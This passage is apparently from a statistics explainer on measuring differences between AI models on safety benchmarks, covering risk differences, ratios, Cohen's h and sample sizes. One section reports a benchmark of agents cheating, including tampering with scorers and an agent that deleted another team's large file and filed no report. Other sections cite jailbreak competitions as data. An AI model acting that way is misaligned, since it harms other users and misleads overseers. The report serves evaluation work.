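Those standard errors are for a single model's score. For an ARR, the effect of clustering depends on whether the gap between the models varies from group to group. The clustered version of the paired formula subtracts the ARR from each item's score of +1, 0 or −1, adds up the results within each group, and then squares each group's total. Dividing the square root of the sum of these squares by N gives the clustered standard error. Clustering changes the interval little when the gap is similar across groups, but makes it much wider when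 the gap comes mostly from a few groups.

Kotawala found that the fourth- and fifth-ranked models on MMLU-Pro were 6.6 points apart, a gap that about 430 questions would resolve if the questions were treated as independent. But the gap was concentrated in certain subjects, and accounting for clustering by subject raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains. It also raised the number of unresolved pairs of neighbouring models from four to six out of nine. The estimate is rough because there are only 14 subjects, and other ways of grouping the questions left between five and nine pairs unresolved.

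Suppose the 1,000 invented items were 100 harmful requests, each disguised in ten ways. If the correlation between item scores within a request were 0.3, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7. The interval for the ARR would widen from 0.25 to 3.75 points to about −1.4 to 5.4 points, and the gap would no longer be significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired and clustered formulas to three or more models.

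The choice of groups can affect an ARR more than variation within each group does. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) tested four models on the same reading questions in several languages. Resampling the questions and rerunning the models moved a score in any one language by about one point, while the differences between languages had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points. Clarus-7B and gemma2-9B differed by 8.8 points in English and by 9.0 points in the opposite direction in German, so a single ARR for the two models would not describe their difference in either language.

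Repeated runs of the same item also form a cluster. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with five runs each. Treating each model's 495 outcomes as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 differences between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

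The reason is that most problems gave the same result every time. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems. Zhou and colleagues express the variance of a score as

(variance between items + average variance within an item/R)/N

where R is the number of runs. More runs shrink only the second term. Even endless repetition would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% at most, so they advise spending most of the budget on new problems.

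Wang finds a much larger benefit from repeated runs. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that a gap has to reach 11 points to be significant with the unpaired formula and 8 with the paired one, but only 2 to 4 if evaluators also average over many runs. The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues' figures are for individual scores, where most of the variation comes from differences in difficulty between items. Pairing removes most of those differences, and what remains is largely run-to-run variation, which averaging reduces. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature of 0.3, which probably contributes to the difference in results. For an ARR between two similar models, repeated runs can therefore be worth the money, provided the evaluator averages them within each item before calculating the standard error.

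Setting the temperature to 0, as ObjexMT did, is a less attractive way to remove run-to-run variation. Miller advises against it unless the model will be used at that setting, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between items.

### These items or items like them

The right interval depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, and the same distinction applies to an ARR.

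If the ARR describes only the items in the benchmark, all of its uncertainty comes from variation in the models' answers. If both models answered deterministically, the ARR would have no uncertainty, and the better model would make exactly 20 fewer errors on the 1,000 invented items. Kotawala notes that no hypothesis test is necessary in that case. This version of the ARR suits a developer who has a fixed list of past incidents and wants to know how many the new model repeats. Wang compares it to a driving theory test with published questions.

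Most safety claims are about similar requests in general, so the relevant interval is the paired one, 0.25 to 3.75 percentage points. The better model's 20-item lead on this test is an estimate of its lead on such requests, and another 1,000 items might have given a lead of 3 or 37.

Using the same interval for both purposes can understate or overstate the uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues' pooled intervals were about half the proper width for new problems and about twice the proper width for the fixed set. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, describes a similar problem with the common method of dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, that method gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. NIST also tested a statistical model that estimates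 each question's difficulty, which narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy but required extra assumptions.

An evaluator can use the same analysis to decide whether to add items or runs. The models that NIST tested averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Their results varied less between runs but more between items on the table task than on the fallacy task. Adding items would therefore improve the precision of a score more on the table task, and adding runs would help relatively more on the fallacy task.

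Even the wider interval covers only items from the same source. It assumes that the benchmark is a random sample of some population, which is rarely true. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 most recent public problems on a website (one later dropped out), and call the wider interpretation an idealisation. Departing from the assumption does more damage when a developer builds a safety benchmark from prompts that the baseline model has already failed. If the baseline fails them again, c is zero by construction and any other model can only match or beat it. The ARR will then favour the other model even if both models fail equally often on all other prompts.

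## Relative risk: ratio of successes or ratio of failures

Subtracting failure rates gives the same one-point difference for a fall from 50% to 49% as for a fall from 1% to 0%. Dividing them shows that 98% of the failures remain in the first case and none in the second. But an evaluator could also divide the accuracies, which can give a very different ratio for the same two models.

### Two ratios for one pair of models

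| Baseline accuracy | Better model's accuracy | ARR | Accuracy ratio | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.0% (gpt-4.1) | 61.2% (kimi-k2) | 12.2 points | 1.25 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points | 1.06 | 0.5 |
| 99.0% | 99.8% | 0.8 points | 1.008 | 0.2 |

The failure ratio is what relative risk (RR) usually means for a bad outcome. The two ratios rank these comparisons in opposite orders. The ObjexMT pair in the top row shows the largest improvement by accuracy ratio, while the pair in the bottom row shows a trivial one. The bottom row shows the largest improvement by failure ratio, since the better model fails one fifth as often.

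No model can score above 100%, so if the baseline model scores 99%, the accuracy ratio cannot exceed 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The failure ratio has a similar weakness when accuracy is low. If accuracy rises from 1% to 5%, the accuracy ratio is 5 but the failure ratio is 0.96, which is close to no change.

A failure ratio based on few failures is also very imprecise. With 1,000 items, the models in the bottom row fail 10 and 2 times. Statisticians calculate the confidence interval for a ratio on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error for independent samples is

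SE = √(1/F₀ + 1/F₁ − 2/N)

F₀ and F₁ are the numbers of failures and N is the number of items per model. Here the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.91, so the better model might have anywhere from 9% to 96% fewer failures than the baseline.

When both models answer the same items, the standard error becomes √((b + c)/(F₀ × F₁)), where b and c are the counts of discordant items from the ARR calculation. In the invented example of 1,000 items, the models failed 100 and 80 items, and b and c were 50 and 30. The failure ratio is 0.8, with a paired interval of 0.66 to 0.97. The unpaired formula gives 0.60 to 1.06, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

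The odds ratio, which divides one model's odds of failing by the other's, avoids the choice between successes and failures. For kimi-k2 and gpt-4.1 it is (0.388/0.612)/(0.510/0.490), or about 0.61. Counting successes gives 1.64, which is 1/0.61. Its drawback is that readers easily mistake it for a relative risk. The two are nearly equal when failures are rare (0.198 and 0.2 in the bottom row), but when failures are common the odds ratio is further from 1 and makes the difference look larger.

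### Counting the living or the dead

Medical statisticians have argued about this choice for decades. In 1958 Mindel C. Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, published a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on whether to count the living or the dead. Huitfeldt (2022) recounts in *Mindel C. Sheps* her observation that researchers whose treatment lowers mortality can report the extra survivors, the percentage increase in the living or the percentage decrease in the dead, and that these often differ greatly in size. Sheps argued that there can be good reasons to prefer one of the two ratios, though many statisticians have treated the disagreement between them as a defect of ratios.

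If the polio vaccine never causes polio, it can change the outcome only for people who would otherwise have caught the disease, so the percentage fall in cases is the share of those people it protects. The percentage rise in people without polio has no comparable meaning. Similarly, if smoking never saves anyone, it can change the outcome only for people who would otherwise have lived, so the percentage fall in survivors is the share of those people it kills. Sheps's rule is therefore to count the bad outcomes when an intervention prevents them and the good outcomes when it does harm.

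Huitfeldt traces part of the idea to W. S. Abbott, an entomologist who in 1925 proposed measuring an insecticide by the share of insects it kills among those that would otherwise have survived. Researchers in toxicology, psychology and epidemiology have since rediscovered the idea several times, but few applied researchers use it.

In *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), which borrows Sheps's title, Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues work out when each ratio would stay the same from one group of patients to another. One of their examples is penicillin, which lowers the risk of rheumatic fever after a throat infection. Suppose 40% of patients have a bacterial strain that makes penicillin fully protective, the drug does nothing for the others, and the strain is unrelated to a patient's risk without treatment. Penicillin then prevents 40% of cases, so the relative risk is 0.6 whether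 3% or 0.3% of a group would fall ill without treatment. The ARR is ten times larger in the higher-risk group.

Penicillin can also cause anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. If one patient in 1,000 carries a gene that makes the drug trigger this reaction, the drug harms one in 1,000 of those who would otherwise have been fine. In that case, the survival ratio stays constant. This is the ratio between the shares of patients who do *not* have the event with and without the drug. On a benchmark, it is the accuracy ratio.

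Huitfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that these results need strong assumptions. The treatment has to work in one direction only, and whatever makes a patient respond has to be unrelated to the patient's baseline risk. A filter that blocks 60% of a model's harmful answers would fit the same pattern, with a failure ratio of 0.4 whether the unfiltered model gave harmful answers to half of all requests or to 1% of them. The ratio would not stay at 0.4 if disguised requests that get harmful answers from the model also tended to get those answers past the filter.

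The choice of ratio matters most for harms. A study in Israel found that Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. For a patient whose risk is already 1%, applying that relative risk gives 3.2% after vaccination. Applying the study's survival ratio, which compares the chances of avoiding myocarditis and was 0.999973, gives about 1.003%. A doctor might advise against the vaccine if the risk would rise to 3.2%, but disregard a rise to 1.003%.

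Researchers often do not know in advance whether an intervention will help or harm. For such cases, Huitfeldt and colleagues recommend the switch relative risk, which equals the ordinary relative risk if the intervention makes the event less common and the survival ratio if it makes the event more common.

### Choosing a ratio for a safety benchmark

The failure ratio is usually the better choice for a safety benchmark, because the evaluator wants to prevent failures and the accuracy ratio becomes almost useless once models pass nearly every item.

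Sheps's argument supports this choice more strongly when developers change one model than when they replace it with another. A new safeguard resembles a vaccine in that the model without it is the natural baseline, but neither of two rival models is a natural baseline for the other. Replacing gpt-4.1 with kimi-k2 on ObjexMT prevents errors, so Sheps's rule calls for the failure ratio, 0.76. Replacing kimi-k2 with gpt-4.1 causes errors, so the rule calls for the accuracy ratio on the same data, 0.490/0.612 = 0.80. Huitfeldt and colleagues concede a similar point about comparisons between men and women, for which their theory gives no reason to expect a stable effect on any scale.

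The vaccine interpretation also requires that the better model never fails where the baseline succeeded. Medical researchers can rarely check this, but evaluators can, because both models answer every item. In the invented example, the better model fixed 50 of the baseline's 100 failures and introduced 30 new ones. The failure ratio is 0.8, the same as if it had fixed 20 and introduced none. Safety evaluators may need to examine the new failures most closely, but neither ratio reveals them.

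Choosing between the two ratios is harder when a change makes a model less safe. For the map-reduce scaffold that Gringras tested, the failure ratio is 1.30 and the accuracy ratio is 0.90. If the model already fails 80% of the time on a set of questions, the failure ratio predicts an impossible failure rate of 104%, while the accuracy ratio predicts 82%. If it fails 1% of the time, the failure ratio predicts 1.3% and the accuracy ratio predicts 10.5%. Under Sheps's rule, we would use the accuracy ratio, which would be right if splitting up a question made about a tenth of otherwise safe answers unsafe, regardless of the subject. Gringras's results don't fit that assumption well, since the scaffold did no measurable harm on two of the four benchmarks. An evaluator who needs the failure rate on easy questions would get a better estimate by testing the model on some than by applying either ratio.

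"Relative risk" is a misleading name for a ratio of accuracies. Kim and colleagues give kimi-k2 an "RR" of 1.250 against gpt-4.1, next to an absolute risk reduction (ARR) of 0.122. The RR treats success as the "risk", although the ARR uses the risk of failure. The table's caption defines RR as a ratio of accuracies, so the arithmetic is correct. But someone who copied the figure without the caption would probably conclude that the better model fails 25% more often, a mistake that the name "accuracy ratio" would prevent.

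### The measures on ObjexMT's three datasets

A ratio or difference from one benchmark is more useful if it stays roughly the same on other kinds of cases. ObjexMT allows a small test of this because its dialogues come from three sources of very different difficulty. The six models averaged 80.9% on MHJ, where people wrote the attacks, and 57.0% on SafeMTData_1K. They averaged 24.3% on Attack600, where an automated method expanded single harmful requests into conversations.

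The table compares kimi-k2 with gpt-4.1. Kimi-k2's accuracy on Attack600 is calculated from its overall accuracy and the sizes of the three datasets, so the figures in that row are approximate.

| Dataset | gpt-4.1 | kimi-k2 | ARR | Accuracy ratio | Failure ratio | Odds ratio (failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ | 0.816 | 0.857 | 0.041 | 1.05 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| SafeMTData_1K | 0.502 | 0.635 | 0.133 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
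| Attack600 | 0.162 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| All dialogues | 0.490 | 0.612 | 0.122 | 1.25 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

The failure ratio varies least across datasets. Kimi-k2 made 20% to 27% fewer errors than gpt-4.1 on every dataset, while the ARR varied by a factor of four and the accuracy ratio ranged from about 1.05 to about 2. Multiplying gpt-4.1's score on MHJ by the overall accuracy ratio of 1.25 would predict an accuracy of 102% for kimi-k2.

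Chance could explain the remaining variation in the failure ratio. If we treat the two models' answers as independent, a single failure ratio of about 0.77 fits all three datasets (p ≈ 0.26), but a single odds ratio does not (p ≈ 0.01).

However, three datasets and one pair of models are too few to establish a rule, and the failure ratio is less consistent when the same dialogues are divided in other ways. From the shortest quarter of transcripts to the longest, it is 0.76, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.96. Claude-sonnet-4 shows a similar pattern against gpt-4.1, with ratios of 0.77, 0.77, 0.73 and 0.89. When the dialogues are grouped by number of user messages, the failure ratio for kimi-k2 ranges from 0.70 to 0.85. The accuracy ratio still varies more in both breakdowns, from 1.01 to 1.82 by length and from 1.03 to 1.61 by number of messages.

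### Which measures generalize in theory

*Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) treats the question mathematically. Its opening example uses trials of drugs that lower blood pressure, with stroke within five years as the event.

| Patients | Baseline risk | ARR | Relative risk | Survival ratio | Odds ratio | NNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk | 20% | 8 points | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 13 |
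| Mild risk | 1.5% | 0.6 points | 0.6 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 167 |
| All | | 4.5 points | 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.57 | 22 |

Whether the drugs work equally well in both groups depends on the measure. The relative risk is the same, but the ARR is 13 times larger for patients at moderate risk. Colnet and colleagues therefore insist that any claim about whether an effect varies between groups should name the measure and the groups.

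A measure is "collapsible" if its value for the whole population is a weighted average of the subgroup values, with weights that depend only on the make-up of the population and the baseline risks. The ARR is the simplest case, because its weights are the subgroups' shares of the population. The relative risk is also collapsible, but its weights are the subgroups' shares of the baseline events. In ObjexMT, MHJ accounts for 19% of the dialogues but only 7% of gpt-4.1's failures, so its weight is 19% in the overall ARR and 7% in the overall failure ratio.

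The odds ratio is not collapsible, meaning that its value for a whole population need not be an average of its values in the subgroups. In an invented population that Colnet and colleagues use, treatment raises the rate of an event from 20% to 60% in a group of 100 people and from 0.6% to 3.5% in a group of 1,000. The odds of the event become six times higher in each group. For everyone together, the rate rises from 2.4% to 8.6%, and the odds become only 3.9 times higher. The comparison is unbiased, since the two groups are present in the same proportions with and without treatment. A benchmark that mixed 100 hard items with 1,000 easy ones could produce the same discrepancy.

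Huitfeldt and colleagues add another objection to the odds ratio. Doi and colleagues had claimed in 2020 that it does not depend on baseline risk. Huitfeldt and colleagues show that if researchers adjust for enough characteristics to make the factors behind individual responses equally common in two groups, this can guarantee equal odds ratios only if the treatment has no effect or the groups also have the same risks, in which case every other measure is equal too. The odds ratio may still be stable in particular data, but equally common response factors cannot be the reason.

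Colnet and colleagues conclude that the risk difference is likely to be the easiest collapsible measure to generalize, because researchers need less information to recalculate it for a new population. They have to adjust only for characteristics that change the size of the difference and are more or less common in the new population. For other measures, they generally have to adjust for every characteristic that predicts the outcome and differs between the populations. The risk difference can still change from one population to another, as the ARR did when it varied fourfold across the ObjexMT datasets.

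Suppose a deployed judge's conversations were 80% like MHJ and 10% like each of the other datasets. The new ARR is a weighted average of the three in the table:

0.8 × 0.041 + 0.1 × 0.133 + 0.1 × 0.17 ≈ 0.063

This is about half the benchmark's value of 0.122, and calculating it requires only the ARRs and the new proportions. The failure ratio changes much less, from 0.76 on the benchmark to about 0.78 on the new mix, so an evaluator who reused 0.76 would have been nearly right. Calculating the new ratio exactly also requires gpt-4.1's failure rate on each dataset. The ARR is therefore easier to recalculate for a known mix, though in this example the failure ratio is safer to reuse if the new mix is unknown.

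The advantage of the risk difference is also weaker for yes-or-no outcomes, because a constant difference is possible only for some baseline risks. Colnet and colleagues show that each measure would stay constant under some process, and they use Russian roulette as an example for the survival ratio. A shot from a revolver with one bullet in six chambers kills a sixth of the people who would otherwise have survived. The survival ratio is therefore 5/6 in any population, but the risk difference is 17 percentage points if everyone would otherwise have lived and 8 points if half would have died anyway. For binary outcomes, they agree with Sheps in favouring the relative risk for beneficial treatments and the survival ratio for harmful ones.

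### Evidence from medical meta-analyses

Theory can identify the conditions under which a measure would be stable, but we need data to find out how often those conditions hold. Meta-analyses are a good source because each combines several trials of the same treatment, usually with different baseline risks. Engels and colleagues examined 125 meta-analyses in 2000, and Deeks discussed the choice of measure in 2002. Researchers often cite both papers for the view that the risk difference varies more between trials than the relative risk or the odds ratio does.

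Poole, Shrier and VanderWeele challenged the evidence for this view in 2015. Much of it came from counting how often a statistical test detected variation between trials. Such tests can be expected to reject uniformity more often for risk differences than for odds ratios, so a higher count for risk differences may be due to the test rather than to greater variation in the treatments' effects.

Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, revisited the question using 64,929 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews. Their main measure was I², the percentage of the variation between trial results that comes from real differences rather than sampling error. With the most widely used estimation method, I² was zero for about 56% of meta-analyses on either ratio scale and for 48% on the risk difference scale. I² was higher on the risk difference scale than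 on the ratio scales, by more than one percentage point, in about 40% of meta-analyses, and lower in 10% to 15%. The ordering was the same with a second measure of variation and in a subset of 3,125 meta-analyses, one from each review.

Zhao and colleagues describe their findings as supporting evidence, not an assertion, because I² is imprecise when there are few trials or events, and it rises with sample size even if the real variation stays the same. The findings are also averages, and the risk difference was the steadier measure in at least a tenth of meta-analyses.

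The study compared the relative risk with the risk difference and the odds ratio, but not with the survival ratio. It therefore gives AI evaluators some support for expecting a ratio to carry over better than a difference, but no direct support for choosing the ratio of failures over the ratio of successes. Evaluators could repeat the comparison with public leaderboards, treating each dataset as a trial and each pair of models as a treatment and its control.

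### Recalculating the number needed to treat

If the relative risk does stay constant, an evaluator can estimate the NNT for cases that are easier or harder than the benchmark. The better model's failure rate is the baseline rate multiplied by RR, so the ARR is the baseline rate multiplied by (1 − RR), and

NNT = 1/(baseline rate × (1 − RR))

In the stroke example, RR is 0.6, so the number needed to treat is 1/(0.2 × 0.4), or 12.5, for patients at moderate risk and 1/(0.015 × 0.4), or 167, for those at mild risk. Huitfeldt and colleagues point out that Cochrane's handbook also recommends that doctors combine a patient's own baseline risk with a published relative risk.

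The formula for number needed to treat requires the ratio of failures. ObjexMT's "RR" of 1.250 is a ratio of successes, and entering it with gpt-4.1's failure rate of 0.510 gives −7.8, which would mean that the better model does harm. Entering the failure ratio of 0.761 gives the correct value, 8.2.

The next table uses that overall ratio to predict the NNT for parts of the benchmark, and compares the predictions with the actual values.

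| Dialogues | gpt-4.1's failure rate | Predicted NNT | Actual NNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ | 0.184 | 23 | 24 |
| SafeMTData_1K | 0.498 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Attack600 | 0.838 | 5.0 | 6 |
| Longest quarter of transcripts | 0.189 | 22 | 125 |

The predictions for the three datasets are close, and much better than assuming an NNT of 8.2 everywhere, but the same dialogues determined the overall ratio, so this is not an independent test. The prediction for the longest transcripts is wrong by a factor of more than five, even though gpt-4.1's failure rate there is almost the same as on MHJ. An accurate prediction therefore requires both the baseline rate and new cases that resemble the tested ones in whatever determines how much better one model is than the other.

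This extrapolation becomes less reliable as the new baseline rate moves further from the tested range. If gpt-4.1 misread only 1% of an easier set of conversations, the overall ratio would give an NNT of about 420, while the failure ratios for the four length groups would give values from about 300 to about 2,400.

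## Cohen's h and the arcsine scale

Jacob Cohen, an American psychologist, developed h for power analysis rather than for clinical trials. Researchers use power analysis to work out how large a study they need. Cohen (1992) describes it as relating four quantities, any three of which determine the fourth: the sample size, the significance threshold, the size of the true effect and the power, which is the chance of detecting that effect.

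A three-point gap is much easier to detect between 1% and 4% than between 50% and 53%. A single table of sample sizes therefore needs a scale on which equal gaps are about equally easy to detect. Cohen's h was designed to provide one, which explains both its strengths and its weaknesses as a measure of safety.

### Deriving the scale

If a model has a true failure rate of p and answers n independent items, the variance of its observed failure rate is p(1 − p)/n. Laurencelle and Cousineau (2022) point out that this dependence on p makes proportions awkward to compare, since most statistical procedures assume that groups have equal variances. The solution is to transform the proportions with a function f that stretches the scale where the variance is small.

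For a small change in p, the function multiplies the change by its slope, f′(p), and so multiplies the variance by the square of the slope. The new variance should be 1/n for every value of p:

f′(p)² × p(1 − p)/n = 1/n

The slope must therefore be 1/√(p(1 − p)). The function that has this slope and starts at zero is

f(p) = 2·arcsin(√p)

with the angle in radians. It rises from 0 when p is 0% to π, or about 3.14, when p is 100%. The table shows how it works for a benchmark of 1,000 items.

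| True failure rate | Standard error of the observed rate | Slope | Standard error after the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.58 points | 2.0 | 0.032 |
| 10% | 0.95 points | 3.3 | 0.032 |
| 1% | 0.31 points | 10.1 | 0.032 |

On this scale, failure rates of 10% and 5% become 0.644 and 0.451, so h is about 0.19. The corresponding accuracies, 90% and 95%, give an h of the same size with the opposite sign, because f(1 − p) = π − f(p). With h, an evaluator therefore does not have to choose between counting successes and counting failures, as they would with a ratio.

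For independent samples, the variances add, so the standard error of h is

SE = √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The standard error of h depends only on the numbers of items. For kimi-k2 and gpt-4.1 in ObjexMT, h was 0.247 and each model answered 2,817 dialogues. The standard error is therefore √(2/2,817), or 0.027, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.30.

When the gap is small, h is close to the ARR multiplied by the slope:

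h ≈ ARR/√(p(1 − p))

where p is the midpoint of the two rates. For 10% and 5%, this gives 0.05/√(0.075 × 0.925), or 0.190, and the exact value is 0.192. Near 50%, h is about twice the ARR. The approximation works badly if one of the rates is close to zero and the other is several times larger.

### Gaps with the same h

Each row below has an h of about 0.20.

| Lower failure rate | Higher failure rate | ARR | Failure ratio | NNT |
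|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1 point | 0 | 100 |
| 1% | 4% | 3 points | 0.25 | 33 |
| 5% | 10.2% | 5.2 points | 0.49 | 19 |
| 20% | 28.5% | 8.5 points | 0.70 | 12 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points | 0.83 | 10 |

Eliminating a 1% failure rate thus has the same h as cutting a failure rate from 60% to 50%, which prevents ten times as many failures but leaves half the cases failing. The gaps in the rows are alike only in being about equally hard to detect with a test of a given size, and this holds less well in the top row.

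For rare failures, h is roughly 2(√p₀ − √p₁), where p₀ is the baseline failure rate and p₁ is the other model's. Dividing both rates by 100 divides the ARR by 100 and h by 10, but leaves the failure ratio unchanged. This makes h a compromise between a difference and a ratio, which may be why it appeals to people who find the ARR too insensitive at low failure rates and the ratio too dramatic. However, the square root comes from the variance of a proportion, and there is no reason to expect h to match how much people care about preventing failures.

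### An example from tests of cheating

In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a benchmark for reward hacking. The benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models and keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data.

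*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios that cover 11 environments, and the testers run each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

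Two pairs of models from the results have almost the same h:

| Model with the lower rate | Model with the higher rate | Cohen's h | ARR | Failure ratio | NNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) | 0.23 | 3.3 points | 0.20 | 30 |
| Grok 4.7 (50.9%) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 0.24 | 11.9 points | 0.81 | 8.4 |

Replacing Claude Opus 5.5 with GPT-6.2 Astra would prevent about four fifths of Opus's cheating on this benchmark. Replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Grok 4.7 would prevent less than a fifth of Gemini's cheating, but more than three times as many cheating runs in absolute terms. A company that had to use Gemini or Grok would therefore avoid more cheating runs by picking the better model than a company choosing between Opus and GPT. But a company that could not tolerate an agent cheating in half its runs would reject both Gemini and Grok, and h would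 not help with that decision.

The similar values of h correctly indicate that the two gaps are about equally hard to distinguish from chance. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which runs from 0.22 to 0.57 on the arcsine scale. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 130 independent runs. If the other three scores are equally precise, each h has a standard error of √(2/130), or about 0.12, and the 95% intervals for both values of h run from about zero to just under 0.5.

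So neither gap is clearly more than chance on this rough calculation. The gap between the best and worst models is, with an h of 1.65. A paired analysis might be more precise because all the models faced the same scenarios.

The calculation is least reliable for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model with a true rate of 0.8% would cheat about once in 130 independent runs. With so few expected failures, the transformation no longer stabilises the variance, which would be about 1.6/n instead of 1/n. Many safety evaluations have this problem, because the models that evaluators most want to compare often fail only a few times. An exact test on the counts is safer in such cases.

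### Small, medium and large

By convention, an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Cohen's 1988 book, *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, recommends these values for planning a study only when researchers have no better basis for choosing an effect size, and warns that the terms are relative to the field and the research method. Researchers now often use them to interpret results.

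The labels have drawn criticism even as planning tools. The statistician Russell Lenth called them "T-shirt effect sizes", because a researcher who picks "medium" gets the same sample size whatever the study is about. For two independent samples, the number of items per model that gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 level is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/h²

which is about 392 for a small effect, 63 for a medium one and 25 for a large one. A safety team that wanted to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1% would need far more. The h for that gap is only 0.083, so the formula requires about 2,250 items per model. With 392 items, the team would have roughly a one in five chance of finding the improvement.

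The labels can be badly misleading descriptions of results when failures are rare. In November 2026 Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people tried to break the safeguards of AI models. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the hardest model to break and 11.4% of the time against the easiest. The second rate is 38 times the first, but h is 0.58, not far above "medium". That label would understate the difference for a developer choosing between the two models. Participants chose their own attacks, so the models did not face identical tests.

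It is better to decide before the test on the smallest difference worth acting on. The mental health study mentioned earlier used a threshold of h = 0.20, and Gringras used a margin of two percentage points. The choice of scale matters because two points correspond to an h of 0.04 around a failure rate of 50%, but to 0.28 between 0% and 2%. With a threshold of 0.20, a rise from 50% to 59% would be too small to act on, and so would a rise from zero to 0.9%.

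Evaluators can justify a threshold more easily in failures than in units of h, because they can ask how many extra failures per 1,000 cases would be acceptable and how much harm each would cause. The answer will usually depend on the type of failure. Once they have chosen two rates that differ by just enough to matter, h is a convenient way to calculate the sample size, which is what it was designed for.

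### Rare and severe harms

Suppose one model gives usable instructions for a chemical weapon in one of every 10,000 comparable requests, and another never does. The ARR is 0.0001, and h is 0.02, a tenth of the value that counts as small. h is also 0.02 for two models that give unhelpfully curt replies 51% and 50% of the time.

In a million comparable requests, the first gap amounts to 100 sets of weapon instructions and the second to 10,000 curt replies. Most people would consider the first far more important. Neither h nor the ARR shows this, because none of the four measures includes the severity of the event. But the ARR can be multiplied by the number of cases and the estimated harm per failure. There is no similar calculation for h, and its labels make it easy to dismiss the gap before considering what the failure is.

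The scale stretches differences near zero, but not enough to prevent this. A safeguard that cut the rate of dangerous answers from 1% to 0.01% would eliminate 99% of them, yet its h would be 0.18, still below the threshold for "small".

A negligible h is still useful as a warning that an ordinary benchmark is unlikely to detect the gap. For an h of 0.02, the sample size formula gives about 39,000 items per model. Even that is too few, since the model with the higher failure rate would be expected to fail only about four times. On a safety benchmark with 1,000 items, most likely neither model would fail at all, and the observed h would be zero.

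### Adapting h to paired answers

The standard error of h assumes that each model has its own set of items. If both models answer the same items, and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the standard error for a small gap is approximately

SE ≈ √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

In the invented example, the models failed 10% and 8% of 1,000 items, and the discordant items split 50 to 30. Cohen's h is 0.070 whether or not the analysis accounts for pairing, but doing so narrows the interval from [−0.02, 0.16] to [0.01, 0.13].

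Power calculations are easier to get wrong. Kotawala, whose analysis of leaderboards used the correct paired formula, also examined a tempting shortcut. It starts from a sample size for unpaired data and multiplies it by (1 − ρ) to allow for the pairing. This works only if the starting figure includes the variance of both models' scores. With the figure

(1.96 + 0.84)²/h²

the result is about half the number of items needed, because the formula has the variance of only one score. The variance of a difference between two scores is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) when the accuracies are nearly equal, and the shortcut loses the factor of two.

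Kotawala's worked example has two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3. Their h is about 0.103.

| Method | Unpaired figure | After multiplying by 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, with one model's variance | 736 | 515 |
| Same adjustment, with both models' variances | 1,471 | 1,030 |
| Paired formula | | 1,028 |

An evaluator who used the shortcut and tested 515 items would have about a 51% chance of detecting the gap, instead of the intended 80%. The mistake matters most for closely matched models. If the comparison actually requires 1,028 items, a benchmark with 800 would wrongly appear large enough, while one with 10,000 would be large enough by either calculation.

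Kotawala proves that the ratio between the two answers approaches one half as the gap shrinks, and that its difference from one half grows with the square of the gap. At an accuracy of 50%, that difference is about a third of the squared gap, so a gap of five points shifts the ratio by less than 0.001. Among 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, the ratio ranged from 0.487 to 0.562, with a median of 0.500.

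It is less clear how easily standard software leads people into this error. Kotawala reports that Cohen's textbook formula, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr all return 736 for this example, while the statsmodels package returns 1,471. The claim about the first three is hard to reconcile with the standard error of h, which implies that two independent samples need 1,471 items each. A researcher would need 736 items to compare a single sample with a fixed rate.

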